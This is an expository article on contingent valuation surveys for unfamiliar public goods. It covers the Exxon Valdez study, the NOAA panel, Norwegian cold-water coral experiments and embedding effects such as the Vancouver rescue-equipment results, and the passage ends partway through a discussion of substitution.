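# Contingent valuation of unfamiliar goods: embedding, scope insensitivity and protest answers

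## How contingent valuation prices what has no market

Contingent valuation (CV) is a survey method for estimating what people would pay for goods that nobody sells, such as clear air over a national park or the survival of a remote species. Researchers describe a change in the good and a way of paying for it, then ask respondents how much they would pay. The method is called contingent because the answers depend on that description. Governments use the results to weigh the costs and benefits of public projects, and officials in the United States have also used them to claim damages from polluters.

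The method produces three recurring anomalies with unfamiliar goods, meaning goods that a respondent has not previously known, paid for or weighed against other things. In embedding, a good gets a different value when researchers price it alone than when they price it as part of a larger good. In scope insensitivity, stated value rises little or not at all when the quantity of the good rises. Protest answers are zeros, refusals or extreme sums that people give to reject the question or its terms, not to report a value. Since the 1980s economists and psychologists have argued over whether such results come from badly made surveys or from asking people for values they do not have.

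### Public goods and passive use

Cleaner air is a public good. Nobody can exclude a household from its benefits, and one household's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others. Bread differs on both counts, because a baker can refuse anyone who does not pay and a loaf can be eaten only once. Private sellers of a public good therefore have little they can charge for, no market price forms, and each person has a reason to let others pay. Since everyone enjoys the same good at once, its total value is the sum of what each person would pay, and a few dollars per household can add up to billions across a country.

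Economists can infer part of the value of some public goods from related spending, such as what anglers spend to reach a clean river. Passive-use value (also called nonuse or existence value) is the value people place on a thing they never use, and it leaves almost no evidence in markets. The economist John Krutilla drew attention to it in 1967, when he observed that many people value natural wonders simply for existing. Carson, Flores and Meade (2000), in *Contingent Valuation*, give the example of a tract of land that a government could either lease for strip mining or turn into a sanctuary for endangered species, closed to visitors. The sanctuary's entire benefit is passive use, so an analyst who counts only market evidence would value it at zero.

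Some economists accept a value of zero for passive use because they think it has no place in policy decisions. Others think the value is real but can't be expressed in money, and would leave it to politicians or experts. CV is for people who reject both positions. A real referendum would also capture passive-use value, but Carson (2012) points out in *Contingent Valuation* that Americans never get to vote on such questions nationally and seldom do locally.

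### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the largest sum a person would give up to get a change and be no worse off. In symbols, it is the sum that solves

v(y − WTP, q1) = v(y, q0)

where y is the person's income, q0 is the amount of the public good without the programme, and q1 is the larger amount with it. The function v gives the highest level of well-being (economists say "utility") that the person can reach from a given income and a given amount of the public good, at fixed market prices. The right-hand side is life without the programme on a full income; the left-hand side is life with the programme after paying for it. If a household on $50,000 a year would be exactly as well off with escort ships for oil tankers and $49,970 as with no ships and $50,000, its WTP for the ships is $30.

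Willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest sum that would compensate a person for a loss or for forgoing a gain. For a person who goes without q1, WTA solves v(y + WTA, q0) = v(y, q1). WTA usually exceeds WTP for the same change, and Carson reports that the gap is about as large in real transactions as in surveys.

### A survey, step by step

The escort ships come from a real survey, probably the most famous in the field. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* how they ran it for the State of Alaska after the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. They developed the wording over eighteen months of focus groups, trial interviews and four pilot surveys.

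The final interview took place in people's homes and lasted about 40 minutes, nearly half of it spent on the scenario. Interviewers used maps, photographs and cards to show where the Sound lies, how far the oil had travelled and what it had killed. They told people that searchers had found 22,600 dead birds, that scientists estimated the true toll at 75,000 to 150,000, that no species faced extinction, and that the bird populations would recover within three to five years. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) write in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*, the original report to the state, that respondents also heard that another such spill was almost certain within ten years without new measures. Under the proposed programme, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound to prevent accidents and to contain the oil if one happened.

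The survey then described the payment method. Oil companies would pay a special tax, and each household would pay a one-time tax to the federal government. The team had also tried higher oil prices as the payment method in the pilots, but Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had made petrol prices unstable, and people might have reacted to that instead. A single payment also strains a household's budget more than instalments do, which tends to lower stated willingness to pay.

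The interviewer then read out some reasons that other people had for opposing the programme, so that a "no" would feel acceptable. Next, the interviewer asked whether the respondent would vote for or against the programme at a cost of $10, $30, $60 or $120, assigned at random. The interviewer followed up with a higher cost for anyone who voted for the programme and a lower cost for everyone else.

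The remaining questions covered why people had voted as they did, how much damage they had pictured, whether they believed the ships would work, and what they earned. Researchers need these answers because respondents do not always value the good as the survey describes it. About a third thought the ships would prevent only some of the damage, or none, and they were willing to pay less. When the team recalculated median WTP as if everyone had fully trusted the programme, it rose from $30 to $42. Respondents could also change their votes late in the interview, and at the end they guessed who had paid for the survey. The most common guess, at 42 per cent, was Exxon or the oil companies.

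### Three ways to ask for a value

Survey designers disagree most about the value question. The open-ended version asks for the largest sum the respondent would pay. Every answer is a number, so even a small sample is informative, but people find it hard to come up with a number. Carson and colleagues say the answers usually include many zeros, few very small amounts and a small fraction of very large ones.

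A payment card makes the task easier. It is a printed list of sums, and the respondent circles the highest one she would pay. But the list can influence her answer. MARBEFES's *Guidelines for the application of Stated Preference methods*, a handbook from a European marine research project, identifies the largest sum on the card as a particular concern.

In the referendum format, which the Alaska team used, each respondent sees one cost and votes yes or no. This kind of choice is familiar to shoppers and voters, but a vote shows only whether WTP lies above or below the stated cost, and some people say yes to whatever an interviewer proposes. Economists favour the format for its incentives. Carson, drawing on work with Theodore Groves, lists the conditions under which a respondent can do no better than vote truthfully: she believes the survey may influence the government, the government can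 make her pay if the programme goes ahead, and her answer will not affect what it offers her later. The Alaska interview added a second cost, which breaks the last condition. Someone willing to pay $30 may reject $60 because she suspects that the government would waste the difference. The team accepted some downward bias in exchange for more precise estimates.

Different question formats yield different values for the same good, and yes/no questions usually yield the highest. Critics conclude that respondents have no settled value to report. Carson and colleagues answer that the formats carry different incentives, so rational people should respond to them differently. Either explanation would account for the gap, so the gap alone cannot show which is right.

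### From votes to dollars

Votes still have to become a sum of money. Suppose researchers put costs of $10, $30, $60 and $120 to four random groups, and 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent say yes. The safest calculation credits each person with the least that the votes allow:

| Share of respondents | What the votes imply about WTP | Amount credited | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | below $10 | $0 | $0 |
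| 20% (70 − 50) | from $10 to just under $30 | $10 | $2 |
| 20% (50 − 30) | from $30 to just under $60 | $30 | $6 |
| 20% (30 − 10) | from $60 to just under $120 | $60 | $12 |
| 10% | $120 or more | $120 | $12 |

The contributions add up to $32. If people voted truthfully and the groups represent the population, mean WTP is at least $32 and may be much higher. This calculation is called the Turnbull estimator, and Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, complain that researchers often mistake its lower bound for an estimate of the mean.

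The estimated total depends heavily on the people who accept the highest cost, because nobody knows how much more they would have paid. In the example they are a tenth of the sample and supply more than a third of the total. Real data are usually worse. Whitehead and colleagues reconstructed 120 data sets from 51 published articles and found that on average 23 per cent of respondents still said yes at the highest cost. In 22 per cent of the comparisons between costs, the share saying yes rose with the cost, which should not happen, though small samples may explain much of it.

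The Alaska votes had the same long tail. Support was 67 per cent at $10, 52 per cent at $30, 51 per cent at $60 and 34 per cent at $120. Using the second votes as well, Carson and colleagues put the lower bound on the mean at $53.60. A smooth curve through the same data gave a mean of $97, and a curve that allowed for some people placing no value on the good gave $79. The median hardly changed, so the 1992 report relied on the median of $31 per household, which came to $2.8 billion across the English-speaking households of the United States. This was a cautious choice, since the lower bound on the mean would have produced $4.87 billion.

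### The oil spill and the courts

For its first 25 years, CV mainly interested academics and government analysts. Robert Davis did the first known study, of recreation areas in Maine, for his 1963 Harvard doctoral thesis. Lawyers became interested after Congress, in 1980, made polluters liable for damage to natural resources. The Department of the Interior then wrote rules for measuring this damage that ranked CV last among the permitted techniques. In *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), a federal appeals court found that ranking unjustified. It also held that the public could recover damages for lost passive-use value if it could be measured reliably.

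The Exxon Valdez had run aground the same year, and Alaska sued. Carson compares economists' estimate of the loss from cancelled recreation in the Sound, about $4 million, with the billions in the CV study. The study's total consisted almost entirely of passive-use value, because its sample contained no Alaskan households. The team completed 1,043 interviews, with a response rate of 75 per cent, and a repeat survey two years later gave nearly the same estimates. Carson and colleagues acknowledged that in principle they should have measured WTA, because the public already owned the undamaged Sound. But respondents tend to find offers of compensation for a public loss implausible, so the team asked about WTP and accepted that the answer would be too low.

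Exxon had meanwhile hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to test the method. Their results appear in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). In one experiment, people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, later wrote that Exxon had no influence over what the team chose to study. No court ever ruled on the Alaskan figure. Exxon settled for $1 billion in damages and restitution, on top of the more than $2 billion it spent on response and restoration. The magazine Choices (1993) reports that after the settlement, Exxon and the American Petroleum Institute commissioned further tests through a consulting firm, which presented a group of them in Washington in April 1992. The overall conclusion of Exxon's research was that CV is unreliable.

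### The NOAA panel

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to address the dispute because it was the federal agency responsible for writing damage rules under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. It appointed a panel led by two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, with the economists Edward Leamer, Paul Portney and Roy Radner and the survey researcher Howard Schuman as members. Solow and Schuman had earlier advised the Alaska team, which might make a sceptic wary, but the panel criticised that study for not checking well enough whether respondents believed what they were told about nature's recovery.

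Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, concluded that CV can yield estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". A good study would give judges and juries a benchmark, but the panel expected them to keep arguing over the figure because it was convinced that hypothetical questions make people overstate what they would pay. It cited an experiment on two Montana rivers in which one group was asked whether they would give money to keep the water flowing and another was given the chance to donate on the spot. More people promised money than gave it, although those who gave paid about as much as the others had promised.

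The panel set strict conditions to offset this bias. Interviews should preferably be face to face and should ask about WTP, the more conservative measure. Just before the vote, interviewers should remind people of similar resources that remain undamaged, and they should offer a "no answer" option beside yes and no. Survey designers would have to prove that their results were reliable.

The panel also firmly recommended the referendum format. It argued that people almost never have to put a figure on a public good, so their answers to an open-ended question will shift with trivial details of the survey, and that anyone who takes the question seriously will notice they can make a point by naming a huge sum they won't have to pay. A vote on a stated tax resembles something citizens really do and gives them no strategic reason to lie.

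That preference became standard practice. Whitehead and colleagues, writing in November 2025, call the single yes/no question the "gold standard" for eliciting values, while documenting how messy its data can be. CV has also spread well beyond oil spills. By 2012 Carson could cite thousands of studies in more than 130 countries, on subjects from vaccines to sports arenas. The MARBEFES handbook, published online in 2026, teaches CV to people who assess marine policy. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* shows officials how to use CV and related surveys for costs and benefits that have no price, and a government report, *Applications of non-use values in the context of culture and heritage report*, covers an experiment on what the Natural History Museum is worth to people who do not visit it.

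### What the method assumes

The equation for WTP has a solution only if each person can rank every combination of money and the public good, and some sum of money exactly balances the change in the good. The ranking must also be stable, so that different wording or a different list of prices would produce the same sum. Respondents must also understand the scenario, believe it, and answer as they would if the tax were real. Researchers can test understanding and belief with follow-up questions, and they can sometimes compare what people promise to pay with what they actually pay. Everything else depends on the assumption that respondents already have well-defined preferences for the good, which the interviewer only uncovers, and this assumption is much harder to test.

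Critics of CV, some of them on Exxon's research team, have argued that nobody can have such preferences for a good they have never experienced. Carson and colleagues think this argument would also rule out many ordinary choices. Shoppers constantly buy products that are new to them, voters choose candidates who have never held office, and no economics textbook makes experience a condition of rational choice. Most CV studies, they add, concern sums between $5 and $250 per household and spend 20 to 40 minutes explaining the good, more attention than most people give to choosing a novel or a new restaurant.

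This is a good reply to the claim that choice requires experience. It is weaker evidence that the preference existed before the interview, since 40 minutes of maps and photographs could create a value as well as reveal one. The comparison with shopping is also imperfect. Arrow and colleagues saw that a firm surveying demand for an untried product has the same problem as a CV researcher, except that the firm can check its forecast if the product goes on sale.

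## What makes a good unfamiliar, and what people then answer from

A shopper who tries a new brand of cereal has eaten cereal before, has paid for it, and has gone without other things to buy it. Respondents in contingent valuation surveys often lack one or more of these kinds of experience. Some do not know the good, some know it well but have never paid for anything like it, and some have never weighed it against the other things they want, so they do not know how much of anything else they would give up for it.

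Strawberries are familiar in all these ways. A regular shopper knows the taste, remembers roughly what a punnet costs and can think of other uses for the money. A hunter in a state that gives out free goose permits by lottery knows the marsh and the birds better than any interviewer could describe them. He spends weekends and petrol money on hunting every autumn, so he has often weighed it against other things he could do. But he has never bought a permit and may struggle to name a price. A taxpayer can be in the reverse position: she helps to fund the coastguard every year but may never have asked herself what it is worth to her. Coral on the floor of a cold sea is unfamiliar in every way, since most people do not know it exists, have never paid for it and have never had to choose between it and something else.

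With maps, photographs and 40 minutes, an interviewer can teach respondents a good deal about an unfamiliar good. It is much harder to give them experience of paying for such goods or choosing between them. Lienhoop and MacMillan point out that people who know a good can retrieve a preference they already have, but governments most need CV for complex or unfamiliar public goods, for which respondents may not have a fully formed preference.

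### Three views of the respondent

In his 1991 article *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked what researchers assume about people when eliciting their values. One view, which he called articulated values, is that people already hold an answer to most questions a researcher might ask, so the researcher's job is to word the question clearly and record the reply.

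The opposite extreme is the view he called basic values, that people have settled answers only to the few questions they have met often enough to think through. For everything else, they must work out an answer from general commitments, perhaps to fairness or to leaving nature alone. Someone in a hurry may reason badly or forget a relevant commitment.

The view he called partial perspectives lies between the two. It holds that people have stable opinions about parts of an issue but haven't put the parts together. Someone from a fishing town may be sure that young fish need protection and equally sure that trawler crews should keep their jobs. When she is asked about a marine reserve, both opinions are good starting points, but she hasn't yet reached a conclusion about the reserve itself.

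Each view leads to a different mistake when it does not fit the respondent. A researcher who wrongly assumes that people have articulated values will still get a number, because people tend to answer what they are asked, and will mistake an effect of the wording for a preference. A researcher who wrongly assumes that people have only basic values will explain and prompt at length, and may talk a respondent out of an opinion she has held for years. A researcher who wrongly expects partial perspectives will offer several ways of looking at the issue, which distracts people who had made up their minds and gives ready-made positions to people who had none.

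Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, report that most researchers take a middle position, that consumers construct their preferences when they are new to a kind of product. If so, the right view depends on the good. Articulated values are plausible for strawberries but close to impossible for something that respondents first hear of in the survey. It is still unclear whether anything else stable lies behind their answers in that case.

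### Cold-water coral in Norway

Norway's cold-water coral is a good test case. The world's largest known concentration of it lies off the Norwegian coast. Most of it grows 200 to 400 metres down, deeper than people normally dive, and scientists discovered most of the reefs only recently. According to Hakai Magazine's *Valuing the Unknown*, fewer than five per cent of Norwegians had heard of it. In *Willingness to pay for unfamiliar public goods*, Aanesen, Armstrong and colleagues (2015) studied how much Norwegians would pay to protect it.

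Sandorf, Campbell and Hanley (2017), in *Disentangling the Influence of Knowledge on Attribute Non-Attendance*, report that the team held 24 workshops in 22 municipalities in the spring of 2013. Each workshop had 12 to 23 people, and 397 people in total gave usable answers. The sample matched the population well on age and sex but was much more educated, as 57 per cent had gone beyond high school, compared with 30 per cent of Norwegians.

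Every workshop began with the same 25-minute talk on what the corals are, where they grow, what threatens them and how far the law already protects them. The presenter also explained that more protection would cost money to manage and could force fishing boats and oil and gas companies to move elsewhere. Participants saw photographs of intact reefs and of reefs that trawling and drilling had crushed. They could ask questions, and then they took an eight-question quiz. The mean score was 6.5, and 56 per cent of participants got seven or eight answers right.

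After a further five-minute talk on how to fill in the survey, they turned to the valuation. It was a choice experiment, a relative of CV in which people choose between packages that differ in several features, one of which is the cost. LaRiviere, Czajkowski and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Experience, Knowledge and Signals on Willingness to Pay*, reproduce one of the 12 cards that each person received:

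| | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected area | 5,000 km² | 10,000 km² | 2,445 km² |
| Attractive to industry | To oil/gas and fisheries | To neither | To some degree, to both |
| Important as nursery and hiding place for fish | No | Yes | No |
| Cost per household per year | 100 kroner | 1,000 kroner | 0 |

The money would come from a tax earmarked for a coral fund. Participants also learned that the government was considering larger reserves and that its decision would depend on public support, so they had some reason to take the cards seriously.

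Nobody in a choice experiment states a WTP. Researchers estimate how strongly each feature, including cost, pushes people towards an option, and then divide:

WTP for a feature = −(weight of the feature) ÷ (weight of cost)

In one of LaRiviere and colleagues' models of the coral choices, importance for fish has a weight of 0.7123 and each 1,000 kroner of cost has a weight of −0.4533. Dividing the first weight by the size of the second gives 1.57, so people would pay about 1,570 kroner more for a reserve that shelters fish than for one that does not. The same calculation gives about 240 kroner for enlarging the protected area to 10,000 km² and an amount indistinguishable from zero for enlarging it to 5,000 km².

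Aanesen and colleagues put average WTP for protection at EUR 274–287. The reefs' possible role as fish habitat explained more of it than anything else, and likely harm to fishing or the oil and gas industry did not reduce it. They also found large differences between people, and the baseline estimates in Sandorf and colleagues give an idea of how large. If tastes follow the bell curve that the model assumes, about 30 per cent of participants would have preferred no enlargement to the smaller one, other things equal, and about 14 per cent would have preferred a reserve that was not important for fish. Participants split almost evenly on areas that matter to the oil and gas industry.

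### How firm the number is

The highest cost on any card in the workshops was 1,000 kroner, or about EUR 116 at the exchange rate that Sandorf and colleagues use. The average WTP of EUR 274 is more than twice that, so it rests on the assumption that the pattern in people's responses to costs between 100 and 1,000 kroner continues at higher costs. The Alaska survey had the same problem with people who accepted its highest price.

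Cost is also a weak foundation here because many participants seem to have ignored it. Twelve per cent said afterwards that cost had not been important to their choices, but Sandorf and colleagues estimate from the pattern of choices that the true share was about 44 per cent. When people ignore cost, its estimated weight shrinks towards zero, and because willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by that weight, the resulting values become enormous. In a model that assumes everyone considered every feature, the median willingness to pay for fish habitat is 14,859 kroner and the mean is 75,106. When Sandorf and colleagues allowed for people who ignored some features, the median fell to 8 kroner, less than one euro, and the mean to 164.

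Neither pair of figures is very reliable. The lower pair leaves out cases where a person probably ignored either cost or habitat, which seems to pull many individual estimates towards zero. A participant who would pay 5,000 kroner also has little reason to care whether the cost on a card is 400 or 800, so her choices look much like those of someone who never read the cost line. Still, the same set of choices has yielded averages that differ by a factor of more than 400, depending on how the analyst treats cost.

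People who scored above average on the quiz, which covered only the biology of the reefs, were more likely to take fish habitat into account (nearly all did, against 75 per cent of the others) but less likely to consider cost (47 per cent against 63). Sandorf and colleagues suggest several explanations, among them that a talk devoted to coral may give the impression that coral must be important, however balanced its content, and that high scorers may have cared more about the reefs. On either explanation, the participants who had learned most about the reefs were no better at weighing them against money, and perhaps worse.

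### What the average measures

If hardly anyone in the room had heard of the coral an hour earlier, the average willingness to pay (WTP) cannot measure a value that participants had already fully formed. The equation for WTP assumes that people have a ranking, but most of them had never thought of coral as something to rank before the talk.

The importance of fish habitat suggests that participants reasoned from something they already cared about to something new, which is how people answer on Fischhoff's view of basic values or partial perspectives. At first, it was unclear what they cared about. Margrethe Aanesen told Hakai Magazine that people might have wanted to protect the coral itself or the fish that live around it, and said of the two motives, "We were not able to untangle this."

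A follow-up study, *Willingness to pay to protect cold-water coral* (Armstrong, Aanesen and colleagues, 2019), combined new workshops in Norway and Ireland with an internet survey of Norwegians, covering 546 people in total. Average WTP was 341 kroner for a small increase in the protected area, 424 for a large one and 880 for importance as fish habitat. Many people, and the Irish as a group, would pay nothing to protect coral for its own sake, but the great majority in both countries would pay to protect it as habitat. In the internet survey, 63 per cent said their main reason was that the reefs support marine life, whether or not people ever catch it. Respondents appear to have had a fairly stable concern for sea creatures, which the researchers then connected to coral.

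That connection is less certain than the cards implied. Each card stated that an area was or was not important for fish, but Aanesen and Armstrong (2019), in *Trading Off Co-produced Marine Ecosystem Services*, write that scientists have not verified that coral reefs in general are important habitat for young fish, although fish do seem to gather around them. Much of the measured value therefore depends on an unsettled question in marine biology. This is reasonable, since the value of a mine also depends on what geologists find in it. But the average also depends on how the reefs were described, and a talk that presented the nursery hypothesis more cautiously would probably have produced a lower one.

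Whether this disqualifies the number depends on its use. The number is a reasonable starting point for forecasting how Norwegians would vote on a coral tax after a proper public debate, because voters also inform themselves before they decide. LaRiviere and colleagues make this point in defence of giving respondents information. The number is a much weaker measure of what Norwegians lose today when a trawler flattens a reef. More than 95 per cent of them did not know the reefs existed, and an analyst who multiplies the workshop average by the number of households assumes that every household shares a concern that a few hundred people formed there. No survey can establish that people can be worse off for losses they never hear about, although that is a respectable position in ethics.

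Other deep-sea surveys have produced widely different values. In *Twenty Thousand Sterling Under the Sea*, Hanley, Hynes and colleagues (2013) asked Scottish households about new protected areas, and separated the value of the species' existence from the chance that deep-sea organisms would one day yield medicines. Carlesi, in an Italian study of the Mediterranean deep sea, compares Scottish values of £70–77 with Norwegian values of EUR 274–287 and Irish values of EUR 0–10. The spread does not prove that people made the values up, because the goods, questions and countries differ. Aanesen thinks that the financial crisis, which hit Ireland hard, helps to explain why the Irish in her own surveys were less willing to pay. Even so, the spread gives a government little basis for predicting the results of the next survey.

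### Telling people how much they know

As a hidden experiment in the coral workshops, the researchers told a random half of the participants their quiz scores before handing out the choice cards. A score carries no information about coral, so on the simplest account, people who already had a value for the reefs should choose the same way whether or not they knew their score.

LaRiviere, Czajkowski and colleagues (2014) report in *The value of familiarity* that learning their score raised willingness to pay by $85–129 among well-informed respondents, those with seven or eight correct answers. It had no such effect on other respondents.

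The evidence that the score had some effect is stronger than the evidence for any particular amount. In the discussion paper that came before the article, high scorers who knew their scores would pay $85 for the smaller reserve and $129 for the larger. High scorers who did not know their scores had values of −$142 and −$44, though neither figure differs significantly from zero. These figures imply an effect of $227 for the smaller reserve and $173 for the larger, while the discussion paper's summary puts it at $150 to $200. Each of the two groups had only about 110 members.

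LaRiviere and colleagues offer an explanation that fits standard economics. A person who is unsure whether she has understood the issue is also unsure what the reserve is worth to her, so if she is cautious, she will not commit money. A good score removes the doubt. But they acknowledge that other explanations fit just as well. People who learn that they are experts may start to feel like connoisseurs, feel responsible for the reefs, or be in a generous mood after good news. The higher figure is the better measure of value if the score removed doubt, but the worse one if it put people in a good mood, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

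*What is the Causal Effect of Knowledge on Preferences?* (LaRiviere, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2015) varied how many facts people around the Tay estuary in Scotland read about a plan to restore wetlands, which would reduce flooding and shelter wildlife. Respondents took a nine-question quiz online, read three, six or nine facts, chose the most they would pay from a list of 20 sums, and retook the quiz. Those who read more facts learned more, but absorbed a smaller share of what they read. The extra facts did not significantly change their WTP.

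People may have interpreted the new facts to suit what they already thought. Or they may have already looked into flooding as far as they thought worthwhile and reached a view. The second explanation is plausible for this good, because the restoration project was well publicised and many local people buy flood insurance, so they have paid for protection and weighed it against other spending. Norwegians had no such background for coral. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Scottish experiment changed the facts people had and the Norwegian one changed their confidence. But it is what one would expect if values settle as people gain experience of a good.

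### Familiar goods and familiar tasks

LaRiviere and colleagues also compared the coral participants with 558 visitors to beaches in Northern Ireland, who chose between beaches with different levels of litter, wildlife and health risk. Beach visitors can learn from direct experience, whereas the Norwegians had only a talk. In both surveys, the half of participants who were more familiar with the good chose more consistently, meaning that the features on the cards explained more of their choices. They were also willing to pay more for the best possible beach (£26.46 per visit against £12.82) and the best coral reserve (3,121 kroner against 1,109).

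This does not show that familiarity raises values, because people who like beaches visit them more often, and people who like marine life may listen more closely to a talk about it. In the coral case, part of the difference is because high scorers gave less weight to cost. Consistent answers are also not necessarily accurate. Someone who always picks the reserve with the most fish, whatever it costs, is perfectly consistent but has told researchers almost nothing about what she would pay.

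Schlaepfer and Fischhoff (2010), in *When Are Preferences Consistent?*, focus on the task rather than the good. They argue that people choose consistently, in both surveys and markets, only if the task is familiar or the setting provides cues that make up for unfamiliarity, such as prices in a competitive market or advice from a trusted and knowledgeable source. Economists usually trust purchases more than survey answers. By this argument, purchases often look more reliable because shops provide many such cues, and a survey with equally good cues could be as reliable.

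The idea has a testable consequence for hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. Kanya and colleagues (2019) reviewed 50 papers with 159 comparisons and found that stated WTP averaged 3.2 times actual WTP, with ratios from 0.7 to 11.8. Meta-analyses before 2012 had relied on variables from standard economic theory and found no consistent pattern in the bias. In *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012), Schlaepfer and Fischhoff added one variable for task familiarity and another for contextual cues, which improved the models substantially. Since researchers do not assign goods to studies at random, surveys with familiar tasks may differ from the rest in other ways.

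Cues are harder to rely on when the good is new. A shopper who uses the market price of strawberries as a cue is relying on the judgment of many other people who have eaten them. In the coral workshops, however, the closest thing to a trusted and knowledgeable source was the presenter, and the only prices were those the researchers had printed on the cards.

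## Embedding: the same good priced alone and as part of a larger one

The other goods a survey mentions can also act as a cue. Someone who hears about coral, seabirds and clean rivers may start to wonder how much money she can spare for each, while someone who hears only about coral doesn't think about the others.

Embedding is the gap between a good's value when priced alone and its value when priced as part of a larger good. Researchers usually test for it with two groups. People in the first group state their willingness to pay (WTP) for the small good. People in the second state their WTP for a larger good that includes it, then say how much of that sum they would put towards the small one. If the two figures for the small good differ by more than chance would explain, the survey shows embedding.

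### A word with several meanings

Researchers have used "embedding" much more loosely than this. Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?*, apply it whenever people give similar sums where economic theory suggests different ones. Carson and Mitchell (1995), in *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys*, call the term "ill-defined" and would rather drop it. They have a point, because some of the patterns called embedding are compatible with perfectly consistent preferences and others are not.

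A sequence effect occurs when a respondent who has already received and paid for one good will pay less for the next than if it had been offered first. Neither good has to contain the other. For example, a household that has just paid for cleaner air in Chicago may offer less for cleaner air over the Grand Canyon.

A programme that protects forests and fish is nested in one that protects the same forests and fish as well as birds. Nesting is only a relation between goods, so it is not an anomaly. If separate groups value the two programmes, the larger should be worth at least as much as the smaller, provided that people don't object to protecting birds.

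Scope insensitivity is the failure of stated values to respond to a change in the quantity of one good, such as 200,000 birds instead of 2,000. Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, distinguish this from embedding, a term they use only for cases where people are willing to pay less for a good after valuing a broader one that includes it.

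### Rescue equipment in Vancouver

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch made the term "embedding" famous with an experiment reported in *Valuing public goods* (1992). They telephoned adults in the Vancouver area and divided them into three groups of roughly 70. The largest good in the study was an improvement in "environmental services", which included parks, wildlife, pollution control and disaster preparedness. Disaster preparedness in turn included equipment and trained staff for rescues.

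One group stated its willingness to pay (WTP) for the whole bundle, then how much of that total should go to preparedness, and then how much of the preparedness amount should go to rescue. Another group stated its WTP for preparedness and then how much of that should go to rescue. The last group stated its WTP for rescue alone.

| Good | Began with environmental services: mean (median) | Began with preparedness: mean (median) | Asked only about rescue: mean (median) |
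|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 ($50) | not asked | not asked |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 ($10) | $152 ($50) | not asked |
| Rescue equipment and staff | $14 ($1) | $75 ($16) | $123 ($25) |

Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, observes that these data contain two different embedding effects. One is in the bottom row, which shows willingness to pay for rescue equipment. People offered an average of $123 when asked about the equipment alone, but only $14, almost 90% less, when asked about it after two larger categories that included it. The median fell by an even larger proportion, from $25 to $1, so a few generous respondents cannot fully explain the drop.

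The other effect is in the sums each group named first. On average, people offered $136 for all environmental services, $152 for disaster preparedness and $123 for rescue equipment, so the size of the category made almost no difference. Kahneman and Knetsch called this perfect embedding. By the definitions above, it is instead a case of nested goods failing to differ in value, and the evidence for it is weaker than for the first effect. With 70 people in a group and a few very large answers, an average can easily be off by tens of dollars. The median for rescue equipment was also only half the median for the larger goods.

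### From $85 to 29 cents

Research that Exxon sponsored after the Alaskan spill produced a more extreme result. Kemp and Maxwell (1993), in *Exploring a Budget Context for Contingent Valuation Estimates*, asked one group only about a programme to reduce the risk of oil spills off Alaska. Their average WTP was $85. Another group first stated a total WTP for a broad set of public programmes, then divided it step by step into narrower categories until they reached Alaskan oil spills. Their average WTP for that category was $0.29.

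The two values differ by a factor of 293. Over 100 million households, a survey that priced the good alone would support a programme costing $8.5 billion, while one that priced it as part of a larger good would support a programme costing $29 million. Exxon had an interest in which figure a court might believe, and would have liked the conclusion that neither meant anything. But Exxon's sponsorship does not make the arithmetic wrong, and economists who defend contingent valuation have mostly argued about what such falls mean.

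### Two lakes

Their reply starts from the fact that goods can substitute for each other. Suppose a town has two polluted lakes, equally close and equally pretty. A household would pay $30 to have either one cleaned. Once it has a clean lake to swim in, a second is a minor luxury, for which it would pay another $10. In the notation used earlier for WTP, with v for well-being and y for income:

v(y − 30, one clean lake) = v(y, no clean lake)

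v(y − 40, two clean lakes) = v(y − 30, one clean lake)

Combining the two lines gives v(y − 40, two clean lakes) = v(y, no clean lake), so the household would pay $40 for both lakes at once. Either lake is worth $30 if it comes first and $10 if it comes second, and the household is consistent in valuing them this way. An analyst who surveys the lakes separately and adds the two $30 answers gets $60, which is 50% more than the pair is worth.

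The goods do not have to be equally attractive. Carson and colleagues give an invented case in which people would pay $100 for cleaner air in Chicago and then $30 for cleaner air over the Grand Canyon. People asked about the canyon first would pay $60 for it and then $70 for Chicago. The total is $130 in either order, but the amount people would pay for each good depends on which comes first.

Limited income works in the same direction. Each payment leaves the household with less money for everything else, so it gives up the next dollar more reluctantly. The order effect reverses for losses. If the town starts with two clean lakes and a factory pollutes them one after the other, the household would need about $10 to make up for the first loss and about $30 for the second, because the second takes away its last place to swim.

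A person who would pay $20 for any one environmental good has not offered to pay $20 for each of thousands. A popular objection to CV overlooks this. In *Misleading Quantification*, a lawyer's attack on the method, Niewijk argues that a WTP of $20 for one good implies a similar sum for each of thousands of others, for a total many times a household's income. At $20 each, 2,500 goods would indeed consume an income of $50,000, but Carson and colleagues attribute the mistake to the analyst who adds up the separate values. The objection still counts against anyone who publishes those values without saying that they cannot be added.

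### Can substitution account for 29 cents?

A fall from $30 to $10 is easy to believe, but the same explanation is much less convincing for a fall from $85 to $0.29. Income explains very little of the larger fall. A household on $50,000 that has already paid $1,000 for all the other programmes on the list is 2 per cent poorer. If its WTP for Alaska were proportional to its income, $85 would become $83.30. In most CV studies WTP rises less than proportionally with income, so the true effect should be even smaller.

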